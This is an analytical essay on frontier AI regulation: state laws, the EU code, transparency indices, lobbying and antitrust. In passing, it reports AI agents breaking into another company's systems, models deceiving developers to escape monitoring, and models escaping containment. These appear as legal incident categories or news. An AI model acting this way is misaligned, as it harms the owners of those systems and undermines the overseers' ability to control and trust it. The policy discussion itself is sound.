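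- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model. A smaller company can stick to basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and languages. A large one must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outsiders took part.
- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
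- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- No frontier developer may punish employees responsible for safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

The public can read the frameworks and the model reports, but not the incident reports or the summaries about internal use. Developers may black out parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

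California's definition of an incident is narrow. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophe has killed or seriously hurt more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 and caused no known injuries, so California probably did not require a report unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in this way. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because these show what might cause the next crash. The federal draft of June 2026 came closer to that practice because its definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, did not require actual harm.

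SB 53's narrow definition was one of many concessions its supporters made to reduce opposition. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and made risk assessments of internal models confidential.

A $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer that expected to lose $20 million in sales by admitting a bad test result could hide the result, pay the maximum fine for one violation and still be $19 million ahead. But it would also risk harming its reputation and committing further violations, and an employee might report it, so the protection for whistleblowers matters more than the fine.

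Anthropic supported the bill. It wrote to legislators that the requirements would formalize practices that it and several rivals already followed, and that without a law companies would have growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that

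- small companies can also build dangerous models, so a revenue test makes little sense;
- hackers and foreign governments might steal the summaries about internal use;
- developers should be free to leave out secrets without having to justify each redaction;
- $1 million was too much for a paperwork error, and companies should have 60 days to correct one.

The worry about theft is reasonable, since a state emergency office has little experience guarding AI secrets. The argument about redactions is weaker, because if a company can leave things out without marking where, nobody can ask whether the omission was justified.

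OpenAI had asked Newsom that August to treat companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. SB 53 adopted a small part of this idea by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed this move towards common rules, and Meta called the law a positive step.

### New York's RAISE Act

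New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The New York bill was stricter than California's. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that she proposed replacing the bill's text with California's wording, and that legislators then won back some stricter terms. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

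The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats most of SB 53 but differs in a few ways. A framework must describe the company's practices "in detail". Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. A large developer must also register with a new state office, name any owner of 5% or more if it is privately held, and pay a share of the office's costs.

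That office may prove to be the biggest difference between the New York and California laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, whereas California would generally need a new statute. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that a research centre at Binghamton University would help the office review companies' frameworks. Even so, the act mainly penalizes developers for missing or false documents and for breaking their own frameworks.

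OpenAI and Anthropic both voiced support for New York's RAISE Act, but a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president campaigned against one of the act's sponsors, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that a group of technology companies and universities also ran advertisements against the bill. After the governor brought the act close to California's law, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) called this alignment a positive step.

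### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms. A code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, explains how companies can meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the act binds companies either way, so a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies.

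OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta declined, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The code does go further in at least one provision, on outside evaluations. According to CSIS, the act leaves them optional, while the code generally requires them for the most powerful models, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find qualified experts. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the copyright rules.

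Companies that sign the European code give their full safety frameworks and their reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where needed to deal with the risks. Under California's law, the public can read the frameworks, not just summaries, but the state government receives much less confidential detail.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU act and code |
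|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary if needed |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

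For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

### How far the consensus on safety frameworks goes

CSIS, a think tank, compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European code, the pledges companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. CSIS calls this an emerging consensus.

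Good evidence supports the claim. The California and New York legislatures both stated in their laws that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. Politicians of both parties have also accepted the idea. The New York Senate passed the RAISE amendments 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and the bipartisan federal draft of June 2026 closely followed the state laws. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure was among the few subjects on which large developers and safety advocates already agreed.

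But the nine texts are not independent judgments, because many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on them, as CSIS itself points out. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped lead the European code's work on transparency and co-wrote the California report behind SB 53. Anthropic's proposal was also one of the nine, so it is not surprising that the texts resemble what companies already do. Their similarity shows what the people involved could accept, but not whether these rules would prevent a catastrophe.

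Requiring developers to publish a plan also doesn't ensure that the plan is good. Suppose a developer's framework promises that two employees will spend an afternoon trying to get each new model to help with a biological weapon. If the company publishes this, covers the other required subjects and keeps its promise, it has probably complied with SB 53. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Existing frameworks give some reason for concern. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the best company scored only 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

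Those low ratings also support the case for disclosure, since SaferAI could hardly have rated frameworks that companies kept secret. Publication lets outsiders identify weak plans, and SB 53 holds a company accountable if it lies about its plan or ignores it. Companies and lawmakers agree on the duty to have a plan, but not on how safe the plan must make a model. New York legislators tried to set a limit by forbidding the release of models that were too dangerous, but that provision was dropped.

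### Training data and AB 2013

There is much less agreement about training data. Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to post documentation of the data behind any generative AI system released to Californians since 2022, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarizes it. They must describe the sources and approximate size of their datasets, and disclose whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material and whether they bought or licensed any of it. Unlike SB 53, the law has no compute threshold or revenue test, so it also covers start-ups.

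Copyright owners want developers to disclose their training data because they can't easily sue over the use of their work if they don't know about it. Customers may want this information too, to judge whether a model is biased or was trained on the questions in a test it later passed. Developers reply that their choice of data is one of their most valuable secrets, because rivals can buy the same chips and read the same research papers.

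AI companies also have a reason not to disclose their training data: copyright holders can use the disclosure to sue them. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed the training data, including a collection of books called Books3. In July, authors who sued Meta used that list in their complaint. When Meta released Llama 2 later that month, its paper mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, which is 1,500 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. A company can therefore support publishing safety frameworks and oppose publishing data sources without being inconsistent.

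xAI sued California in December 2025 to stop AB 2013, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case went on. The company's objections to data disclosure in California and to the copyright chapter in Europe look much alike.

The European Union requires more specific information. Under the Commission's template for the public summary of training data, a large developer must list the top 10% of internet domains it collected material from, ranked by amount of content. A newspaper can learn from the list whether it was a major source, but not which of its articles the developer used.

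The federal package from Obernolte and Trahan could leave Americans with less information about training data. Trahan's office told Saxena that the package would override AB 2013 and other state laws for three years. The package would replace the states' rules on safety frameworks and incidents with federal ones, but the Future of Privacy Forum does not mention training data in its account of the proposed federal reports.

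### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, measures how much companies disclose. It uses 100 yes-or-no questions about how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Two researchers scored each company from public information, and the companies could then contest the results. A company's score is the number of questions on which it disclosed enough.

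The ten companies in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored an average of 37 out of 100. Meta scored highest, with 54, and Amazon lowest, with 12. The companies earned only 20% of the available points for training data and 17% for computing. In May 2024 the average rose to 58, partly because the researchers had started asking companies to submit information directly. In the December 2025 edition it fell to 40, with Meta at 31 and xAI at 14, and training data was still among the areas where companies disclosed the least. The researchers had revised the questions and changed some of the companies, so the drop is not an exact measure of how much disclosure declined.

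The index gives a company a point for disclosing a test result, whether the result is good or bad, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. IBM's score of 95 in 2025 is some evidence against the argument that companies can't disclose much more than they do. But IBM sells to banks and other businesses that want to know what they are buying, and its models are smaller than the ones at the frontier, so OpenAI or Google might lose more by disclosing as much.

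## Company interests as an explanation

A law that made every developer disclose as much as IBM does would barely burden IBM but might burden OpenAI a good deal. Cases like this suggest that the whole disagreement arose because each company favours rules that burden its rivals more than itself. If this simple theory is right, more discussion would not have produced agreement in 2023, because no rule can give every company an advantage over its rivals.

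### Capture, rivals' costs and bootleggers

Critics who accused Altman of seeking regulatory capture in 2023 mostly had in mind the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory that established firms ask for strict rules, such as licences, to keep new competitors out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so a good law that companies lobbied for is not capture. The definition also covers rules that are too weak, or the absence of rules, when they meet both conditions.

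A firm can also profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule raises its competitors' costs too. The usual name for this strategy comes from Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). The firm can gain at once, even if its competitors all stay in business, whereas a firm that cuts prices to bankrupt a competitor loses money until the competitor gives up. According to the summary in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, the strategy is profitable when the extra demand that reaches the firm outweighs the rise in its own costs. The paper credits a 1982 paper by Oster with the first formal model of firms using regulation in this way.

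Regulations can attract supporters with different motives. Bruce Yandle, who was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission in 1983, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for a government council on prices. He was surprised to find that some companies feared he would get rid of costly ones. *Bootleggers and Baptists* compares these companies to bootleggers who supported laws closing bars on Sundays because they could sell more liquor when the bars were shut. Baptists supported the same laws because they objected to drinking. In AI, a campaigner who fears a catastrophe and a laboratory that hopes to keep out start-ups could lobby for the same licensing bill. The head of a laboratory could also have both motives.

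### A rule that costs $5 million

Suppose a law makes every developer spend $5 million a year on reports and audits. One developer has $20 billion in revenue and another has $50 million.

| | Developer with $20 billion | Developer with $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | $5 million, or 0.025% of revenue | $5 million, or 10% of revenue |
| Exemption below $500 million in revenue | $5 million, or 0.025% of revenue | Nothing |

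Without an exemption, the rule might put the small developer out of business. If the large developer makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it has to win $25 million of the small developer's $50 million in sales to recover the $5 million the rule costs it. It could do that if it were the only alternative, but probably not if it had to share the customers with four other large companies. With the exemption, the large developer still pays the $5 million but gains no customers. So a company that wanted to use regulation against start-ups would oppose revenue exemptions. Altman did roughly the opposite in 2023, when he said rules should apply to established companies working on powerful models.

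OpenAI's most serious competitors, such as Google, would find $5 million just as trivial. An economist at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

The same rule can cost companies of the same size very different amounts. A ban on publishing weights would have cost Meta far more than OpenAI in 2023. A company that already does what a law requires would spend little more to comply. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their own practices into law so that competitors have to match them. A fair test of the theory therefore has to start with what each company sells.

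### Predictions for five kinds of company

- A developer of closed models, such as OpenAI, can monitor its customers and withdraw a model, which an open-weight developer can't do. It should want licences that make such control a condition, with no exemption for small firms.
- An open-weight developer, such as Meta in 2023, should oppose licences and any liability for what other people do with altered copies.
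- A seller of business software, such as IBM, should want strict rules for frontier models, which other companies train, and light rules for uses of AI, because those fall on its own customers.
- A chipmaker sells to all the developers and gains whenever they train more. Nvidia should oppose anything that limits training, and care much less about how a bank uses a model.
- An investor in start-ups, such as Andreessen Horowitz, should oppose fixed costs for small companies and be happy with rules that only the giants have to follow.

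The companies' actual positions fit these predictions only moderately well.

| Company | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly as predicted: it wanted licences, but lighter treatment for small firms | Wrong: it proposed federal tests that could not block a release |
| Meta | As predicted: it defended open weights | No clear test, because it released its newest model without the weights |
| IBM | Wrong: it opposed licences and wanted rules on uses | No clear test |
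| Nvidia | As predicted: it accepted licences only for services in high-risk sectors | Partly as predicted |
| Andreessen Horowitz | As predicted: it objected to reporting duties | Partly as predicted |

In total, three predictions succeeded, two failed and three had mixed results. This count is probably too favorable to the explanation, because anyone who works out the predictions now already knows what the companies did.

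IBM is the clearest case where the theory that company interests explain company positions fails. It asked Congress to regulate the banks and employers that buy its software and to leave OpenAI's models alone. IBM also sells software for complying with AI rules and publishes open-weight models that a licensing system might have held back, and either interest could have influenced its position. But if defenders of the theory cite a new interest whenever the first one predicts the wrong position, the theory can explain any position after the fact and can't predict one.

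Competition from China better explains why OpenAI changed its mind about licensing. OpenAI's revenue had grown enormously by 2025, so a costly licence would have given it a bigger advantage over small American firms than in 2023. But by then it also had strong Chinese competitors that published their model weights, and an American licence could not have stopped them from publishing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that firms must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them, according to a Reuters post in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). If company interests explained his position, we would expect him to resist any talk of pausing. But he was describing what a company should do about its own unsafe product and did not propose a limit on everyone's training, so his statement is a mild exception.

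In a comment to antitrust officials, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) asked for rules on cooperation between competitors that would not burden start-ups, which fits the prediction. But a political fund that the firm backs also campaigned against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which puts its heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. An investor that cared only about start-ups would have had little reason to oppose the act. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so its interests are less simple than the prediction implies.

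The theory is weakest at explaining disagreements between companies in the same business. Anthropic supported mandatory outside evaluations in Massachusetts, while OpenAI and Google opposed them. All three sell access to closed models, so the difference must come from something else, such as what each company already does, how it wants the public to see it, or what its leaders believe about the risks.

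### Evidence from submissions and interviews

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), which analyzes responses to a public consultation that the European Commission ran between February and June 2020, before it proposed the AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, the study excluded those from private citizens, organizations outside the EU and respondents who did not identify themselves. That left 505, including 201 from businesses and business associations.

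On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated the importance of six possible legal requirements. These covered the quality of training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. The researchers averaged each respondent's answers, then used regression models to estimate a typical score for each group.

| Group | Support for strict requirements (1 to 5) |
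|---|---|
| Business | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organizations | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than everyone else, but they still rated strict requirements above 4 ("important"). The gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The estimated score for businesses fell from about 4.4 where the sector was weakest to 4.1 where it was strongest, which is consistent with companies wanting more freedom when they have more at stake. Technology companies scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, but this difference could be due to chance.

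The study is limited because its consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT and included only organizations that chose to respond. Averaging six answers also hides whether a company wanted a rule to fall on its competitors. Two companies could both score 4.2 while one wanted strict liability for developers and the other wanted strict record-keeping for users. The results are therefore good evidence that businesses prefer lighter rules, but they provide almost no evidence that businesses use rules against one another.

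Wei and colleagues studied influence more directly, through 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations, in the United States and Europe. Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of them thought AI companies were not yet trying to do this because they still had to make their products commercially successful. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured by companies.

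In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts described companies setting the agenda, for example by telling officials that the United States would lose a race with China if it regulated. In 13 they described ordinary lobbying. The interviewers had first shown them a table of possible methods, which may have raised these counts. The sample was also small and included no one who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. But the lobbying figures the researchers cite fit the general picture. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington grew by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them.

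*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news articles about major international AI events to identify 27 patterns of corporate influence. The catalogue is useful for recognizing these methods but less useful for judging how well they work, because journalists are more likely to write about a successful lobbyist than about one officials ignored.

These studies support a modest version of the theory, in which companies usually want lighter rules for themselves. There is much less evidence for the version in which large companies seek strict rules to keep out small ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that the largest firms in the wider technology industry have often exploited existing regulations rather than asked for new barriers.

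### Lobbying in Brussels and money in elections

A month after Altman asked the Senate for licences, TIME reported, using documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act (cited in Tallberg et al.). In a 2022 paper for European officials, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The Parliament's 2023 text did not treat all such models as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so nobody can say how much OpenAI influenced it.

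Critics thought Altman was hypocritical to ask for strict rules in Washington after OpenAI had worked against them in Brussels. But the licences that OpenAI described to American officials would have applied to future models more capable than GPT-4, whereas the European rules would have applied to models it was already selling. A company would have taken both positions if it believed only future models were dangerous, or if it wanted to look responsible without accepting limits on its current products. The documents don't show which was true of OpenAI.

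By 2026 the companies were also paying for opposing sides in elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was giving $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who want safety rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million that year. Meta put another $65 million into the midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a reporter Mowshowitz quotes. None of these figures are final totals, but the side that wanted lighter rules clearly had much more money.

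The sums are hard to explain by the cost of compliance. If the Massachusetts evaluations cost a developer $4.8 million a year, as estimated earlier, $125 million would pay for 26 years of them. Either the donors expected regulation to cost far more, perhaps through delayed releases, lawsuits or a regulator with the power to block a model, or they cared about more than money. Anthropic's motive is also unclear. It might have donated to get rules that would hurt its competitors, but those rules would bind Anthropic as well, and a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would have made the same donation.

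### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. It was based on a framework that the company had published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe its main provisions:

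- Under the June framework, the rules would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.
- Those developers would test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.
- Outside evaluators would review each developer and would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. They would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and Commerce could not set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.
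- Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- The law would override state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, though not child protection laws.

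The coverage rule is better than the FRONTIER Act's because it would include a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing. Hashim also approves of the provisions on security and on models that break out of containment. His main objection is to the blocking power. The judge would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. As Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out, the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm the model might do if the order were refused.

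Hashim argues that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. He calls the draft the work of a company that wanted to protect itself after a capricious government had attacked it. In June, Commerce had in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. Under the draft, Commerce would have had to go to court first.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote in a published reply that the draft put existing proposals into legal language at policymakers' request and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply and criticizes each point.

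1. On state laws, he said that Congress should override them only for a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down its models.
2. On blocking, he argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.
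3. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, he wrote, and it was probably time to look at them again.
4. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and that developers would have to report a model that broke out and got into outside systems. Anthropic was still working on how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

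Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use but thought the rest was inadequate. He would let the government take a model down before arguing the case in court, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone.

Cimino's reply is persuasive about abuse, since the government never published its evidence against Anthropic's models in June. It is much less persuasive about the evaluators. Fear of an unpredictable government justifies making Commerce prove its case in court, but not preventing it from ever setting a standard for private evaluators. It is also somewhat unclear how much protection the draft would give. Baker Botts reads it as barring every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model, while Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls, which Commerce used in June.

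The draft fits the modest version of the interest theory quite well, but it fits the cunning version badly because competitors would benefit too. Self-certified evaluators would also cost OpenAI and Google little, and every frontier developer would get the same protection in court. David Sacks attacked the low compute threshold in Anthropic's bill and warned that the bill would burden most of Silicon Valley. That seems unlikely if the bill keeps the framework's revenue and spending tests.

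Neither version easily explains why Anthropic backed the stricter Massachusetts bill that summer while circulating a federal draft that would override state rules on outside evaluation. Anthropic (2025) had written when it endorsed California's SB 53 that it preferred federal rules but could not wait for Washington. The draft may have been an attempt to find something Congress would pass, as Cimino implied when he wrote that some members would not support a bill without limits on regulation. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei outlined a stricter law, possibly because the company had listened to its critics or was worried about its reputation.

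### Selfish reasons for good rules

None of this settles whether Anthropic's draft, or any other proposal, would make a good law, because a rule's effects depend on what it requires and not on why its supporters want it. In the late 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them while developing substitutes that it could sell. Whatever DuPont's motives, the limits worked, and the ozone layer is recovering.

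Motives matter when the public has to take a company's word. If OpenAI states that an evaluation would delay its security products by months, a legislator should ask for evidence, because OpenAI gains if people believe it. A legislator who suspects a company of self-interest should look hardest at the clauses where that interest would show, such as exemptions, thresholds, deadlines and the choice of evaluator. In the $5 million example, a suspicious legislator could add the revenue exemption and keep the audits for the large developer, whereas rejecting the whole rule because of the company's motive would lose the audits.

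Opponents of regulation have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, citing statements by Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. The title of the essay *reverse regulatory capture*, on the forum LessWrong, refers to this tactic of warning about capture to avoid regulation. A start-up investor can be right that licences favour large firms even if it says so because it wants no rules.

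### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Companies that do agree with one another may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges weigh the harms and benefits of most kinds of cooperation, an approach called the rule of reason, but they condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as those to fix prices or limit output. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was bad.

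On September 18, 2026, six days after the executives' posts supporting a slowdown, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Court told the engineers much the same.

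Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also uses a statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July. The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which the plaintiffs treat as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

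The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed, and public posts are fairly weak evidence of one. The executives named no speed, date or model, and each had a different plan. A more detailed agreement would be easier for the companies to enforce, but also easier to attack in court. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a coordinated slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research protect it only partly. Since successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, even a small chance of defeat may deter companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had worried that fear of such lawsuits would discourage joint safety testing and information sharing.

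Officials have been more relaxed about cooperation on safety than about a slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no antitrust exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement explaining that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, OpenAI could probably tell Google how someone got past a model's safeguards. Agreeing with Google to hold back their next models until June would be much riskier, and the 2014 statement doesn't cover such agreements.

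Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown for safety was ordinary cooperation or needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from the agencies. The Chamber chose the panel, so it may not represent the profession, but its answer is close to what Woodward and Kanter said. Lawfare published a proposal for such guidance, in which the agencies would promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

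Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have asked whether the antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He has a point, since an agreed slowdown would let the leading companies spend less to keep their lead. In its comment that spring, Andreessen Horowitz had already urged the agencies to stay highly suspicious of competitors that share their plans for future products.

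Antitrust law can help explain why the companies have not agreed on a common speed, but not why they never agreed on a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers, even if that was their whole purpose. The AI companies could likewise have written a bill together in 2023 and taken it to Congress. Even the subscribers who are suing them say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

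## Different beliefs about risk as an explanation

Antitrust law allowed the AI companies to write a bill together in 2023, but they would first have had to agree on what it should prevent. People who expect different dangers want different rules, even when they have no money at stake. For example, a doctor who fears engineered viruses and a lawyer who fears biased hiring software could disagree for years about what the rules should cover.

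If different beliefs about risk cause the disagreement, strong new evidence of a danger should change people's positions regardless of what they sell. If company interests cause it, new evidence should matter only when it changes who gains or loses from a rule.

### Four beliefs in 2023

| Main belief | A person who held it | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models could plausibly cause a catastrophe | Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and winner of the Turing Award | Test or license models before release |
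| Present harms such as bias and fraud matter more | Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who runs an independent institute | Make developers document their data and answer for the harm they do |
| The dangers are exaggerated | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | Regulate applications, and leave research and open models alone |
| Falling behind China is the greater risk | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Spend more on research, and reject pauses |

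Bengio and Gebru both wanted regulation, but for different purposes. They are the best examples for this explanation because neither was selling a frontier model. Bengio signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Within days, Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter dwelt on imagined future dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing.

One person can hold more than one of these beliefs. Schmidt opposed the pause because he thought it would benefit China, yet he also talked about risks to human existence at Schumer's forum. People who share a belief can also want different rules. Altman, Amodei and Musk all took the risk of catastrophe seriously in 2023, but Altman wanted licences, Musk had signed the call for a pause, and Amodei thought a pause made little sense. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed that year likewise endorsed all 50 safety practices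 they were asked about, without settling what the law should require.

Still, some beliefs about risk differ widely. A French comparison of LeCun and Amodei, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, puts LeCun's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe close to zero and Amodei's estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome at 10% to 25%. No review of models is worth its cost if the risk is zero, but almost any review that works is worth it if the risk is 10%.

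### The argument about China

The argument that China matters most has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it great military and economic power.
2. Rules slow American developers down.
3. Chinese developers will not slow down too.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

Whether a rule slows developers depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety framework delays nobody. A 30-day review before release makes each public model 30 days late, but the delays don't add up, because the developer can work on the next model in the meantime. The 60-to-90-day waits in Amodei's plan would add up, because each would postpone the use of a powerful model to build its successor. If the United States were nine months ahead and China never waited, three waits of 90 days would use up the whole lead. The argument is therefore strong against a slowdown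 by one country but weak against disclosure or testing.

President Trump relied on the third step in September 2026, when he wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in the way of AI (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But China has regulated AI for years. According to a comparison in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by February 2025 China required developers to register models, assess their risks and label AI-made content. The United States then had no such federal requirements. However, much of the Chinese law controls what chatbots may tell people, so it is poor evidence that China would accept a limit on how capable its models become.

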